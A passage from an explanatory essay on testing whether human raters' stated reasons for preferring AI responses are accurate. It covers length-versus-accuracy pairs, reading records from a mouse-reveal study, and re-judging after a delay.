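Expert opinion is not a reliable substitute for testing either. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted on average a correlation of 0.44 between reported and actual weights. The true correlation was nearly twice as high. But participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and raters who aren't told to do this may report their weights less accurately.

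A developer could adapt this method by giving a rater many pairs in which accuracy and length vary independently. If the rater keeps writing that she chose the more accurate response, but she usually chooses the longer one whether or not it is more accurate, that is strong evidence against her explanation. If the more accurate responses also tended to be longer, either accuracy or length could explain her choices.

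### What the rater read

A passage cannot have influenced a rater who never read it. De Langis and colleagues recorded what 300 people read as they compared AI responses. Each person judged ten of the 1,000 pairs, and each pair had three raters. The text was blurred, and raters revealed words by moving the mouse over them. The researchers counted a word as read only if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

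They found that raters often decided without finishing the responses. Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the responses they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose, mostly towards the end. Suppose a rater in the invented case rejects a response because it "never warns her that texts can mislead", but the warning is in the last line, which she did not uncover. She may be accurately reporting why she rejected the response, even though her criticism of it is false.

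Records of what raters read can also help explain why some of them misunderstand a clarified case. If an objector writes about a searched phone but never uncovered the sentence saying the partner sent the messages, she probably missed it, and the developer could move it somewhere more prominent. If she read the sentence twice, she may not believe it, and moving it is unlikely to help.

These records are more useful for ruling out a stated reason than for confirming it, because people read many things that do not affect their verdicts. Raters registered only 55 per cent of the words in the responses on average, partly because readers pass quickly over short and predictable words. One missed word is therefore weak evidence against a stated reason, and ruling it out requires a sizeable gap, such as a whole paragraph. Revealing text with a mouse is also less natural than ordinary reading, and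 some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

Raters reread at least one section in 54 per cent of trials. Of those who did, 74 per cent returned last to the response they eventually chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the raters were checking their choice before submitting it. The raters may also have been looking for reasons to give, since they had learned to expect to be asked for them, and the mouse movements would look the same in both cases.

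De Langis and colleagues also wanted to know whether raters who shared a reason agreed more often on the verdict. After each choice, raters gave their reason by selecting "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" or "other". The result was inconclusive (p = 0.055) even without correction for the other comparisons they made, which would weaken it further. Judging by the form of the test, they seem to have compared agreement rates across the five reasons rather than checked whether two raters had given the same one.

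The menu of reasons may have hidden a stronger relationship between raters' reasons and their verdicts. Raters had to decide which response was more helpful, so those who selected "more helpful" as their reason only restated their verdict, and two of them could have had different considerations in mind. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasons and verdicts are unrelated.

### Asking again after a delay

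If a reason produced a rater's verdict and she still holds that reason a week later, she should usually reach the same verdict again. But moral verdicts change more than people might expect. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. The participants judged the dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the first session harder to remember.

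On a seven-point scale, 49 per cent of the ratings changed. Most changes were small, but 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. That share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that such changes are not a problem if people have found good reasons for them. A rater who reverses her verdict should therefore have a chance to explain why.

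A rater's second rationale can count against her first in two ways. She may reach the same verdict but give an unrelated reason, which suggests that the verdict did not depend on the original reason alone. Or she may reverse the verdict while still endorsing the original reason, so something else, such as the weight she gives that reason, must have changed.

To interpret the first pattern, a developer needs to know how often different raters give the same reason. Suppose 80 objectors still object after a week, and coders give 44 of them (55 per cent) the same main code as before. If any two objectors share a main code 50 per cent of the time, a rater's earlier reason predicts her later one only slightly better than another objector's reason does. If they share one only 20 per cent of the time, 55 per cent would be good evidence that raters have lasting reasons of their own.

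Scores for moral reasoning can be unstable too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a correlation of only 0.44 between repeated scores on the Moral Judgment Interview. Another measure from Kohlberg's research tradition reached 0.72. Some of that instability may come from the scoring, so a developer who collects rationales twice should have the same coders label both sets without knowing which came first.

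A rater who judges the same item twice may repeat a false reason, either because she remembers what she wrote or because she has the same mistaken theory about herself both times. She may also give a different reason the second time even though the first was true, since someone with three reasons may mention only one each time. After she has written her second rationale, the developer can show her the first and ask whether she still agrees with it. Her answer would help to distinguish a reason she has abandoned from one she didn't repeat.
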